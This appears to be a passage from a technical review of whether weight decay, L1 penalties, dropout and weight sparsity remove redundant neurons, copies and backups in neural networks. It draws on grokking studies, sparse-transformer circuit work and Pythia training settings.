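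It is less clear that the extra time caused the change. The schedule lowered the learning rate from 0.1 to zero over 200 epochs, including a drop from about 0.0095 to 0.0024 between epochs 160 and 180. Smaller steps make the weights less noisy, which could by itself help small subsets fit the training data. Holding the learning rate constant after epoch 160 would help separate the two explanations.

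### Attention heads during grokking

In the wide networks, redundancy rises late in training, but among attention heads in small grokking networks it changes in a more complicated way. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) trained transformers with four layers of eight heads on addition modulo 97. During training, Verma measured the cosine similarity between heads' attention patterns and reported the average over all pairs of heads in the same layer. A similarity of 1 means that two heads divide their attention in the same way on every example.

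With a decay strength of 1, the similarity between the heads rose from 0.93 at the start to 0.995 around the time of grokking, when the network learned the rule. Most of this rise came between epochs 100 and 200. The similarity later fell to 0.88, mostly between epochs 1,000 and 3,000, while test accuracy stayed high.

These similarities overstate how alike the heads are, because each input has only three tokens: the two numbers and a marker that asks for the answer. In a decoder-only transformer like Verma's, the first position can attend only to itself, so all heads have identical attention there. Two heads might also split their attention evenly at the second position. If one then gives 0.7 to the first number and 0.3 to the second at the third position, while the other does the reverse, as heads 1 and 3 did in the modular addition network, their similarity is still 0.92. A starting value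 of 0.93 is therefore not evidence that the heads are copies, and a fall to 0.88 may be a substantial change.

Heads with similar attention patterns can also write different outputs. Verma partly addressed this by grouping the 32 heads in each network by output similarity. At the first checkpoint, three runs had between 8 and 15 groups. In one run, the number fell to 4 at epoch 160, and in another it stayed between 9 and 12 around the same time. These two runs ended at about epoch 5,000 with 24 and 20 groups, respectively. The third run was too noisy to show a clear pattern.

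This suggests that continued training after grokking made the heads more varied and left fewer of them interchangeable. The opposite happened to the neurons in the wide image classifiers. One possible reason is that weight decay usually penalises an exact copy of a head but not a copy of a ReLU neuron. But nobody has tested this explanation, and the two studies differ in task, architecture and measure of similarity.

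#### Very strong decay

At a decay strength of 10, the heads' attention patterns became identical, with a similarity of 1.000. Verma describes this state as uniform or collapsed attention, and the networks did not grok. If the query and key weights shrink to zero, every head gives the same score to every position and spreads its attention evenly. The heads would then match because none of them selects anything, much as two dead neurons match because neither activates.

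At a decay strength of 1, the heads of the largest model, which had 85 million parameters, were also exactly alike by epoch 3,000, and the model had failed to generalise. The model with 0.82 million parameters grokked reliably at the same strength, so a decay strength that helps one network learn the rule can stop another from learning it.

#### Training for 20,000 epochs

Verma also trained 20 networks for 20,000 epochs to see what would happen long after grokking. Sixteen kept their accuracy and four lost it.

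| Decay strength | Runs that kept their accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.5 | 4 of 5 |
| 1.0 | 3 of 5 |
| 2.0 | 4 of 5 |

With five runs at each strength, these differences are too small to show that stronger decay causes the losses. In one long run that Verma followed closely, the heads became more varied, then more alike, then more varied again. At the end, their similarity rose to 0.99 and test accuracy dropped to 46%. So longer training didn't always produce a stable set of distinct heads, and heads can become alike again because the learned rule is breaking down.

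Verma limits these conclusions to small transformers doing modular arithmetic. The study doesn't compare head similarity across ordinary decay strengths in enough detail to show that decay caused it to rise around grokking. The heads may instead have become alike because the rule briefly required similar attention patterns.

### A simpler function with more spare parts

When weight decay makes neurons identical, the network computes a simpler function, one that a smaller network could compute. But the number of neurons has not changed, so more of them are redundant.

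*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction precise for networks with one hidden layer. It considers changes to the weights that leave the network's output the same for every input, such as splitting a neuron into duplicates or adding neurons that cancel out. A network is irreducible if no such change can give it fewer neurons, and overparameterised otherwise.

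If weight decay turns 500 different ReLU neurons in a layer into ten groups of 50 identical ones, ten larger neurons could do the same job at the same penalty. Weight decay has therefore left the layer with 490 more neurons than it needs.

In *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) conjecture that this limits the complexity of any layer. They argue that weight decay confines the neurons' weights to a bounded region and merges neurons that come too close together, so only a limited number of different neurons can fit, however wide the layer is. Widening the layer beyond that number would add only copies or dead neurons.

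They proved a special case and also found that two image transformers, with 80 million and 300 million parameters, had similar degrees of symmetry in their attention layers. But their measure is based on the distance between neurons' weights, so it counts two neurons with near-zero weights as identical. It cannot by itself show whether a layer's surplus neurons are working copies or dead.

Theiss and colleagues showed that two networks can compute exactly the same function and yet have almost unrelated patterns of similarity between their internal responses to different inputs. Duplicate neurons contribute to this difference, because a signal carried by 50 neurons can count 50 times when researchers compare the networks. Choosing the smallest weights that produce the function can remove the difference. For ReLU neurons, splitting one neuron into 50 copies with the smallest possible weights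 divides each copy's activity by √50, so together they count as much as the original.

Even with small weights, ablating one neuron at a time would make each of the 500 neurons in the ten blocks look unimportant. A researcher who first grouped the identical neurons would have only ten parts to explain.

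## Sparsity penalties and dropout

Weight decay can merge neurons into identical groups without reducing the number of neurons in use. An L1 penalty or a hard limit on the number of nonzero weights acts more directly on the number of neurons in use. Dropout has the opposite effect because it makes spare parts useful during training. This contradicts the argument's fourth premise, that nothing else rewards spare parts.

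### How each pressure treats a spare part

Suppose a unit multiplies two inputs by two weights, adds the results and must output 2. The table compares some ways of doing this.

| Inputs | Weights | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 and 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

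When one input is twice as strong as the other, weight decay still favours using both, while the L1 penalty favours using only the stronger one. When the inputs are equal, as they would be if they came from two copies, weight decay favours an even split. The L1 penalty is the same whether the unit splits its weight evenly or uses one input, so it doesn't push the unit to ignore one copy. It does discourage duplicating a whole ReLU neuron, because two half-strength neurons, each with its own incoming and outgoing weights, have a 41% higher penalty than one full-strength neuron.

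A hard limit on the number of connections ignores the size of the weights. Each connection in a copy takes a place that another connection could fill, so the best possible network keeps a copy only if no other use of those places would lower the training loss more. But if a network needs fewer connections than the limit allows, the limit puts no pressure on it.

Dropout favours copies because it makes a network's output noisy. In the usual modern version, training sets each neuron to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining neurons by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the average output the same. If n copies share a total output of 1 equally, the variance of that output is

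variance = p / ((1 − p) × n)

With p at 0.5, a single neuron outputs either 0 or 2, with a variance of 1. Splitting the same output between two copies reduces the variance to 0.5, and splitting it among ten reduces it to 0.1. If the training loss is squared error, the variance adds directly to the average loss, so the network can lower its loss by spreading the output over more neurons.

Dropout can also maintain a backup because it removes the main part on some training examples. The backup lowers the loss on those examples, so it no longer simply decays.

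This only works for parts small enough for dropout to remove. In the main modular addition network, 44 neurons shared frequency 14. Dropout with probability one half would remove all 44 together about once in 18 trillion tries. Dropout on single neurons therefore strongly rewards spreading a computation across neurons but almost never trains a network to work without a whole mechanism.

### Grokking with L1 and dropout

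Nanda and colleagues compared these pressures on modular addition. They replaced weight decay with either an L1 penalty or dropout on the neurons, kept the other settings the same, and trained three networks with different random starting weights at each setting. None of the networks grokked with L1 strengths of 1, 10 or 100. All three grokked with dropout probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5. The researchers also tried 0.8 but reported grokking only for the two lower values.

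The dropout networks used more frequencies. The table compares them with the five weight decay networks trained on the same task and the same share of the data.

| Training method | Frequencies in each network | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, strength 1 | 5, 4, 3, 4, 4 | 4.0 |
| Dropout, probability 0.2 | 9, 8, 8 | 8.3 |
| Dropout, probability 0.5 | 6, 5, 7 | 6.0 |
| L1 penalty, any strength | did not grok | – |

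Across all the weight decay networks, including those with other moduli, more layers or more training data, the number ranged from two to five.

Nanda and colleagues speculated that weight decay and dropout both encourage a network to spread out its computation, which the trigonometric rule requires. In their view, the L1 penalty instead makes a network use fewer neurons and therefore more frequencies, which prevents it from learning the rule. They suggested that the dropout networks needed redundancy, but also that these networks had not trained long enough.

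The second explanation is at least as plausible as the first. Dropout at 0.5 makes the output four times as variable as dropout at 0.2, so if the need for redundancy determined the number of frequencies, the networks with more dropout should have used more, but they used fewer. The networks with dropout at 0.2 were also clearly worse at the task, with a test accuracy of about 99.6%. The cosine terms explained only 71–74% of the variation in their logits, compared with 86–89% at a dropout of 0.5 and 95% in the main weight decay network.

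These networks also had no weight decay to shrink frequencies that contributed little, so some of the extra frequencies may be left over from an incomplete cleanup. Removing one frequency at a time from a dropout network would help show whether the network can still perform the task with the remaining frequencies. The number of frequencies alone cannot show this, and using more neurons for each frequency could also make a network robust to dropout.

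### Why the L1 result does not generalise

The L1 strengths were probably far too high. A network whose weights are all zero gives every answer the same probability, so its training loss is 4.73 and its L1 penalty is zero. At a strength of 1, any network with a lower total of loss and penalty must have weights whose absolute values sum to less than 4.73. The transformer had about 226,000 weights, so their average size would have to be below about 0.00002. That is almost certainly too small for the network to learn the task, whether by memorising or by a rule. This assumes the penalty was the plain sum of absolute values, the usual definition.

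The three L1 strengths may also have amounted to a single test. Nanda and colleagues applied weight decay separately from Adam's rescaling, but put the L1 penalty inside the loss, where Adam rescales it too. Once the penalty makes up most of the gradient, increasing its strength tenfold barely changes the step. Each weight would move towards zero by about 0.001 per step at all three strengths. A weight of 0.1 would reach zero after about 100 steps, well before the 1,400 or so steps that memorisation took in the weight decay networks.

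A later experiment shows that an L1 penalty can produce grokking. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, trained a fully connected network on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 97. The network grokked with an L1 penalty, a penalty on squared weights or a penalty on the sum of each matrix's gains. Weakening any of these penalties delayed grokking.

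They also proved a general result about training with a small penalty. If the training loss is well behaved near the starting weights, gradient descent first fits the training data while staying close to those weights. The penalty then takes over, because the gradient of the training loss has become very small. The number of further steps needed to bring the penalty near its lowest value is proportional to

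1 / (learning rate × penalty strength)

Halving the penalty's strength therefore doubles the delay. At the end of the delay, the network generalises only if the solution with the lowest penalty works on new data. The result holds only below some maximum strength, since a stronger penalty can stop the network from fitting the training data. This is consistent with the idea that Nanda and colleagues' L1 penalties were too strong.

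L1 worked better than the squared penalty on a simpler problem with a sparse solution. Notsawo and colleagues tried to recover a list of 100 numbers, only five nonzero, from 30 weighted sums of the list. Many lists fit the 30 sums. With a very weak L1 penalty, training first found a wrong list that fit, and much later found the right one. The squared penalty never found it, because it shrank the entries without setting the unnecessary ones to zero. Strong L1 penalties failed too, because training either settled on a wrong list or its error oscillated.

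For modular addition, it is less obvious which penalty suits the rule, because the rule uses few frequencies but many weights. A single cosine wave in the embedding needs a nonzero weight for each of the 113 input numbers. The absolute values of these weights add up to about 9.6 times that of a single large weight with the same sum of squares. Nanda and colleagues were right that sparsity in weights and sparsity in frequencies can conflict. The later experiment shows that a network can generalise despite this conflict, although the experiment used a different architecture, and good test accuracy doesn't measure how many neurons or frequencies the network used.

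That experiment also weakens the case for tracking cleanup by the sum of the squared weights, a common measure. With the L1 penalty, this sum rose during training, and the network still generalised. The sum falls when weight decay drives cleanup, but other penalties can produce the same improvement in generalisation without that fall.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

The strongest test of sparsity in language models sets a hard limit on the number of nonzero weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code. After every AdamW step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually lowered the number of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000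 was nonzero.

They made two other choices that affected how many parts each model used. They allowed only about a quarter of the values at each point in the network to be nonzero. They also avoided leaving any neuron with fewer than four nonzero weights, to reduce the number of dead neurons, but suspected that this rule preserved some neurons that would otherwise have disappeared.

Gao and colleagues then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. They counted each neuron, each attention channel, and each read from or write to the residual stream as a node, and each nonzero weight between two nodes as an edge. For each task, they trained on–off switches to find the smallest set of nodes that still performed well with every other node held at its average value.

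The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on general code. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detected an opening quotation mark and another recorded which kind it was. An attention head then found the mark and copied its kind to the end of the text.

#### The loss of capability

If the total number of weights stays the same, allowing fewer of them to be nonzero makes the circuits smaller but raises the model's loss. Gao and colleagues could get both smaller circuits and lower loss by making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, which allows more possible positions for those weights. But sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because current chips multiply dense blocks of numbers much faster than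 scattered ones.

They also had difficulty keeping circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this limit and the extra computation as the main obstacles. The method is therefore useful for studying small models but impractical for removing redundancy from the largest ones.

Gao and colleagues found that training on more tokens lowered the models' loss but generally made the circuits larger. The added parts may improve performance, so this doesn't show that redundancy increased, but it is evidence against the expectation that further training will keep simplifying a network, even one with a strict limit on connections.

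#### A duplicate that survived

The sparse models still contained some duplication. One task was to close a Python list with the right number of brackets, which requires tracking how deeply the lists are nested. An attention head in layer 2 computes this depth and writes it to one channel of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues found that layer 3 writes almost the same signal to the same channel. One head in layer 3 essentially repeats the layer 2 computation, and another copies its result.

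They checked this by replacing layer 3's output on that channel with a rescaled version of layer 2's. On general code, the loss rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set layer 3's output to zero. Layer 2's signal could therefore replace more than 80% of what layer 3 contributed. They suspected that layer 3 amplifies the signal, much as heads 1 and 3 amplify the embedding in the modular addition network.

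This is close to an active copy, and it survived in a model with very few connections to spare. That may be partly because the method enforces its limit by keeping the largest weights, whether or not another part of the model already does the same job. Two copies with large weights can therefore both remain, although removing one would free connections for something else.

### Small circuits can hide spare parts

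The 16-fold difference compares the smallest circuits that can do each task, so it does not measure how many backups or copies a model has. If a model has two copies of a part, a search for the smallest circuit favors dropping one of them. Gao and colleagues also rescaled each circuit's logits after the search, which can make up for the missing copy. In the bracket task, they removed the duplicate by hand and strengthened the layer 2 signal to compensate.

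They did run one test that limits how much backup there could be. When they removed each circuit from the full model and left everything else in place, the model became much worse at the task. A complete and independent second mechanism would have prevented this. But the test could have missed a backup for a single part, because removing the whole circuit also removes the parts that the backup relies on. In the quotation mark circuit, for example, a spare attention head would be useless without the neuron that detects the opening mark.

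Gong and colleagues used a better test on GPT-2 small. They removed only the main part and looked for other parts whose importance grew. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes models that would suit this test. They share one architecture with about 416 million weights and range from fully dense to 90% zeros, with three training runs at each level. If sparsity removes backups, the importance of other parts should grow less in models with more zeros.

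#### When the search changes the computation

Searching for a small circuit can also make a distributed computation look compact. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only some sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

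But the search could also find circuits for behaviour the model did not have. Drori changed a pronoun task so that the "correct" next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes got this right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task.

Layer normalisation explains part of the problem. It can scale up whatever remains after an ablation, so if many nodes each add a little to the correct logit, a circuit with only a few of them can still perform well. When Drori fixed the layer-norm divisor at its value in the full model, the circuits needed to reach the same loss became much larger. Drori concluded that the search method was at fault and that the results are weak evidence about whether sparse training is worthwhile.

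Sparse weights do not guarantee a simpler computation either. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning an image transformer made its weights more modular but not its computation. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives more encouraging evidence that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in dense models. But a weight with a clear function can still have a duplicate elsewhere.

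#### Evidence from a model with few active neurons

Another kind of sparse model shows directly that a small circuit can reproduce a prediction while other routes to it remain in the model. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Its weights are dense, but each layer keeps at most 8 of its 8,192 neurons active at a time. For 16 prompts, they looked for a small group of neurons that could reproduce the model's prediction with all other neurons set to zero. Then they removed that group from the full model. The table gives five of the results as shares of the probability the full model assigned to the predicted word.

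| Predicted word | Neurons in the circuit | Probability with the circuit alone | Probability without the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| mirror | 3 | 96% | 90% |
| treasure | 12 | 95% | 61% |
| read | 10 | 96% | 60% |
| eat | 11 | 96% | 20% |
| table | 19 | 96% | 1% |

Three neurons are enough to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but removing them has little effect on the model's prediction. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that redundant pathways support the same word. Removing the circuit for "table", by contrast, almost eliminates the prediction. Circuits that work equally well on their own can therefore differ greatly in how much the rest of the model can replace them.

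The "mirror" result is less extreme than it looks. The probability of "mirror" in the full model was 99.9%, so removing the three neurons cut its odds from about 1,000 to 1 to about 9 to 1, which means the neurons contributed a lot. The test left attention heads in place, so the remaining support may also come from them. The test also cannot show whether the other routes were active all along or became stronger only after the removal, so it does not distinguish copies from backups.

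### Self-repair without dropout

McGrath and colleagues also saw self-repair in language models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be its only source. The effect was fairly local, since removing one attention layer changed the behaviour of only a few later layers.

Dropout could still strengthen self-repair or produce a particular kind of backup. In the same models, late MLP blocks tended to lower the logit of the most likely token, which could cause self-repair without any backup component, as the negative heads do in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues could therefore still be right that dropout produced GPT-2 small's backup name-copying heads.

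Rushing and Nanda discuss an explanation for self-repair that does not involve dropout, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, each layer slightly improves the prediction it receives. A later layer that corrects ordinary mistakes by earlier layers would also correct some of the damage from an ablation. Training would strengthen this correction because it is useful on normal text, and self-repair would be a side effect. They present this as speculation, although they found some evidence for it.

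One could test dropout's role directly by training GPT-2 small on the same data with and without dropout, then measuring how much each head's importance grows when the main name-copying heads are removed. If the backup heads appeared only with dropout, Wang and colleagues' explanation would be right for these heads, though it cannot account for self-repair in general.

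## Whether language models are trained long enough for cleanup

Weight decay works slowly even where it does work against a spare part. The argument's third premise is that training lasts long enough for the penalty on that part to matter. This is plausible for the modular addition transformer, which made 40,000 passes over fewer than 4,000 examples. Language models train with weaker decay and usually make only one pass over most of their text.

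### Fitting first, shrinking later

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that training with very weak decay has two stages. The weights first follow almost the same path as they would without decay, until the training loss stops falling. Large networks usually have many settings of the weights with the same loss, and in the second stage the weights drift through these settings in the direction that reduces the sum of squared weights fastest. This drift becomes noticeable after on the order of 1 / (learning rate × decay strength) steps. Notsawo and colleagues found much the same two stages, with the same order of delay, for small penalties in general.

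Muşat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, gives an example with only two weights. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, 1 + 1 = 2, so any two weights that sum to 2 fit it. Starting from −1 and 1, the weights reached about 0 and 2 within ten training steps, then took a few hundred more to drift to 1 and 1, the only pair that adds every two numbers correctly. The training loss depends only on the sum of the weights, so only weight decay changes the difference between them.

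In this example, the model uses one weight after the first stage and drifts to using both in the second, because weight decay favours an even split between equal inputs. The theory therefore predicts smaller weights, but not necessarily fewer parts.

In other cases the drift does remove a surplus. Boursier and colleagues trained a product of two matrices to fill in the missing half of a 20 × 20 table. The true table had three independent directions, and the product could represent up to ten. The training loss soon fell to almost zero while the surplus directions were still in use. Much later, all but three directions shrank towards zero, and those three matched the true ones.

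#### What the theory requires

Both results describe idealised training with infinitely small steps and a decay strength close to zero. Boursier and colleagues also assume that the loss is smooth and that the weights would stay bounded without decay. Muşat assumes squared error and a network that fits every training example exactly. Above all, the training loss must have stopped falling, because while it can still fall, its gradient can easily outweigh a weak decay.

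Language models and the modular addition transformer do not meet this condition. They are trained with cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the logits grow, so without weight decay their weights would grow forever and the theorem does not apply. Boursier and colleagues leave this case as an open problem.

Muşat's test on modular addition avoids the difficulty by using squared error and simulating the predicted drift instead of training a network in the usual way. The network had 512 hidden neurons and added numbers modulo 37. At every step, a formula gave the best second layer for the current first layer, which kept the error on the training pairs at zero. Test accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000, by which time the first layer represented the numbers as points on circles. Shrinking the weights can therefore be enough to find a general rule,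 at least in this idealised setting.

For cross-entropy, the best evidence on timing comes from experiments. Nanda and colleagues report average grokking times of about 20,000 steps at a decay strength of 0.3, 5,000–10,000 at 1 and 3,000 at 3. (Their text gives the first and last times in the opposite order, probably by mistake, since they also find that weaker decay slows grokking.) Multiplying each time by its decay strength gives 6,000, 5,000–10,000 and 9,000. These products are similar, as the formula predicts, even though the theorem does not cover these networks.

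### Counting the halvings

A weight that the training loss does not support halves every 0.693/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay strength. In the modular addition network, such a weight halves every 693 steps, or about 58 times over the full run of 40,000 steps. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay strength of 0.1, which are more typical of language models, one halving takes about 23,100 steps.

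The learning rate also changes during a real run, so the number of halvings depends on its sum over all steps:

number of halvings = λ × (sum of the learning rates) / 0.693

The language models in *Pythia* (2023) are a convenient case because they have many public checkpoints and were trained almost identically. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) gives their training settings. Each model trains for 143,000 steps with a decay strength of 0.1. The learning rate rises to its peak over the first 1,430 steps, then falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of the peak. Over the whole run, it averages about 55% of the peak. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, the peak is 0.0002 and the learning rates sum to about 15.7, so weight decay alone would halve a weight about 2.3 times.

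| Training run | Peak learning rate | Decay strength | Halvings | Share of an unsupported weight left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 0.001 | 1 | 58 | less than 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Three smallest Pythia models | 0.001 | 0.1 | 11.3 | 0.04% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0002 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 21% |

The modular addition network reached 2.3 halvings at about step 1,600, when it had just finished memorising, and 11.3 at about step 7,900, before cleanup began. This comparison is rough, because a different network could need more or fewer halvings, but it suggests that even the smallest Pythia models had less decay than the modular addition network needed for cleanup.

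Weight decay has even less time to shrink a part that first has to be learned and only later becomes unnecessary, and most of the decay happens early, while the learning rate is high. If a part of Pythia-1.4B lost all support halfway through training, its weights would still have about 69% of their size at the end. A ReLU neuron would keep 47% of its output, which depends on the product of its incoming and outgoing weights. In one of the smallest models, such a neuron would keep about 2%. The third premise is therefore much more plausible for small language models than for large ones.

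These figures assume that an unsupported weight receives no gradient. A spare part that stays active will receive gradients that vary from batch to batch, even if they average to zero. Because Adam rescales gradients, even very small ones can produce steps of ordinary size. If the steps are random, they give the weight a typical size of about √(η/(2λ)), or 0.03 at Pythia-1.4B's peak learning rate. The weight's original value still fades at the calculated rate, so the number of halvings measures how quickly the old computation fades but not how small the weights become.

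#### Longer training with weaker decay

Training for longer at the same settings would add halvings, but the best settings change with the amount of data. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, rewrite an AdamW step as a running average:

new weight = (1 − ηλ) × (old weight) + ηλ × (−Adam's rescaled gradient / λ)

The weights are thus an average of past updates, with the most weight on roughly the last 1/(ηλ) steps. This window is 1,000 steps for the modular addition network. For Pythia-1.4B, it is 50,000 steps at the peak learning rate and 500,000 at the final learning rate, which is more than three times the length of the training run.

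Wang and Aitchison found that the best averaging time covers a roughly constant share of the dataset. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT model for about four passes over a quarter, half or all of a collection of web text. The best weight decay strength fell as the amount of text grew. Han and colleagues' later results for OLMo-2-1B fit this pattern.

If the learning rate and number of passes stay the same, doubling the data doubles the number of steps but halves the best decay strength. At that strength, decay alone would halve a weight as many times over the longer run as over the original one. A developer who follows this rule gets a better model from more data, but the longer run applies no more total decay for cleanup.

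Larger models have the same problem. Wang and Aitchison found that wider models needed stronger decay, but only to offset the lower learning rates they also needed. The evidence for language models comes only from small models with one run per setting, so the rule may not hold exactly at larger scales.

### When a model sees most text only once

Training on each text only once changes what there is to clean up, because memorising a sentence then helps only if all or part of it appears again. In modular addition, the same pairs return on every pass, so a stored answer keeps helping.

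Nanda and colleagues tested this with three small tasks: adding five-digit numbers, continuing a repeated sequence, and finding the one special symbol in a list. They generated new random examples at every step and otherwise kept the settings from modular addition, including the strong weight decay. Training and test loss fell together, and none of the models grokked. When they limited the data to 700 examples for addition and 512 for each of the other tasks, all three grokked.

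However, a network that repeats its training data groks only if the examples are few enough for it to memorise them before it generalises. On modular addition with 113 numbers, networks trained on at least 60% of the pairs generalised without a delay. With 401 numbers, 30% of the pairs was enough to avoid the delay, and Nanda and colleagues could not produce grokking at any weight decay strength from 0.3 to 8.

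Training on new text can also remove harmful memorisation without weight decay. In a grokking network, the memorised answers disturb the output only on pairs outside the training set, so the damage doesn't affect the training loss. In a single pass over the data, each batch is text the model has not seen before. If a memorising circuit makes predictions on that text worse, the training loss rises and the gradient weakens the circuit directly, which can be much faster than weight decay.

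This does not help with harmless redundancy. A dormant backup or an exact copy need not make any prediction worse, so the training loss puts no pressure on the network to remove it. The controls with unlimited data compared training and test loss but did not measure redundancy. They show that grokking needs limited data, but a network can have redundant parts without grokking.

Some memorisation in language models isn't redundant. No general rule gives a person's date of birth, so no generalising circuit can replace the one that stores it. If the date appears often enough in the training text, training keeps reinforcing the weights that store it. Removing those weights would make the model forget the date, much as the network in Doshi and colleagues' experiment forgot the false answers.

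Cleanup is more likely when developers repeat their data many times. Memorisation then lowers the training loss, and if the settings stay fixed, each extra pass gives weight decay more time to act. Small datasets also favour stronger decay. Wang and Aitchison trained image classifiers for 100 passes over subsets of ImageNet, and the decay strength that gave the best accuracy was far higher for the smallest subsets than for the full set. They did not measure whether stronger decay left fewer copies or backups.

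### Weight decay as an aid to optimisation

Developers use weight decay on language models even though these models seem to have little memorisation to clean up. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) argue that it helps mainly by making training work better. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model for 50,000 steps on web text with little repetition. Even without decay, the model did almost equally well on training text and new text, so decay had hardly any gap to close.

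Decay strengths of 0.1 and 0.3 nevertheless gave a lower final training loss than no decay. This is hard to explain if decay acts only as a penalty, since a penalty pulls the weights away from the values that fit the training data best.

D'Angelo and colleagues explain it by the size of each step relative to the weights. An Adam step is about equally large whether the weights are large or small, so it changes small weights proportionally more. They call this ratio the effective learning rate:

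effective learning rate = η / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of squared weights. If decay keeps ‖w‖ at half the size it would otherwise reach, each step turns the weights about twice as far. Early on this makes training noisier and the loss higher. Towards the end, when the learning rate has fallen, the noise fades and the model benefits from having moved further.

To test this, they trained a model without weight decay but adjusted its learning rate to match the ratio in the model with decay at every step. Its loss followed the other model's throughout the run. This is strong evidence that the effective learning rate explains the improvement in loss.

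The match worked only with 32-bit numbers. In bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format that is standard for language models, training without decay failed partway through. In a separate experiment with longer inputs and a learning rate of 0.001, all three bfloat16 runs without decay failed late in training, while training with decay remained stable. Developers therefore have two good reasons to use weight decay that are unrelated to redundancy.

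But decay can improve optimisation and still change how much redundancy a network has. Two models with the same loss curve can have different numbers of copies or backups, and D'Angelo and colleagues did not examine the internals of their models. Comparing the number of backups in two models with matching loss curves, one trained with decay and one without, would be a good test. If the numbers were equal, the shrinking of the weights would itself matter little. If the model with decay had fewer, decay would be removing backups without changing the loss.

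The same study also weakens the case for a link between small weights and good generalisation. D'Angelo and colleagues trained image classifiers for many passes over the data with different learning rates. Some ended with the same training loss and overall weight size but different test errors. The researchers attribute the better results to noise from random batches, which weight decay and a high learning rate together sustain. Ziyin showed that such noise can make neurons identical, so weight decay might even create duplicate neurons by sustaining it, though nobody has tested this in these classifiers.

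### Small cleanups during pretraining

A language model learns many skills at different times, so it might go through many small cleanups that the overall loss hides. Nanda and colleagues trained a model on addition with unlimited data, and it learned the six positions of the answer in separate steps. The loss for each position dropped sharply, but one of these drops was invisible in the average loss because it overlapped with another. These drops didn't involve cleanup, but the average loss would hide a small cleanup just as easily.

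*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) provides the closest evidence from a real language model. Li and colleagues studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on roughly one pass through its data. In each layer of OLMoE, each token passes through a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. The researchers looked for training examples whose loss had become low and stayed low, then matched groups of them with similar questions from standard tests in mathematics, coding, common sense and science.

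Li and colleagues found no single moment at which the whole model grokked. But in the matched groups from mathematics, test accuracy rose well after the loss on the related training examples had levelled off, and the delay was longer for harder examples. They call this local grokking. The result suggests the loss can level off for some data while the model as a whole is still improving, which would give weight decay some time to shrink weights that serve only that data.

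During the delay, after the loss on a group had levelled off, similar inputs began to share more experts, except in the last layer, where their paths grew further apart. The similarity between paths correlated with test accuracy at 0.92 to 0.99 in absolute value. However, any two quantities that change steadily over a few checkpoints will correlate strongly, so this does not show that shared paths caused the improvement.

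This may also not be the same process as grokking in small networks. Li and colleagues count an example as memorised if its loss is low and stable, even if the model has not seen it yet. They acknowledge that earlier work might call this generalisation. The delay may therefore be between learning to predict familiar kinds of text and learning the harder skill of answering test questions. They also focused on questions that the model answered correctly and consistently by the end of training, which makes a late rise in accuracy more likely.

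Local grokking also does not show that anything was removed. Li and colleagues did not vary the decay strength or test whether an older circuit disappeared. More sharing between inputs could mean that the model dropped its separate solution for each input, or that it added a common solution and left the old ones in place. Telling these apart requires ablations at several checkpoints.

D'Angelo and colleagues' account has the stronger evidence, because they reproduced the benefit of decay without using it. Their account doesn't rule out small cleanups, but the number of times decay can halve a weight during training limits how complete they can be. In a model like Pythia-1.4B, decay alone could weaken parts that became unnecessary late in training but could not remove them, so a complete cleanup would also need pressure from the training loss.

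### Training far beyond grokking

Much longer training would give decay more time, but it can also damage what a network has learned. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a small fully connected network on a subset of the MNIST digits for about 10 million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy began to rise after about 100,000 steps, peaked at about a million, and then fell to around 50%, although training accuracy stayed perfect. They saw a similar collapse in a transformer trained on modular addition.

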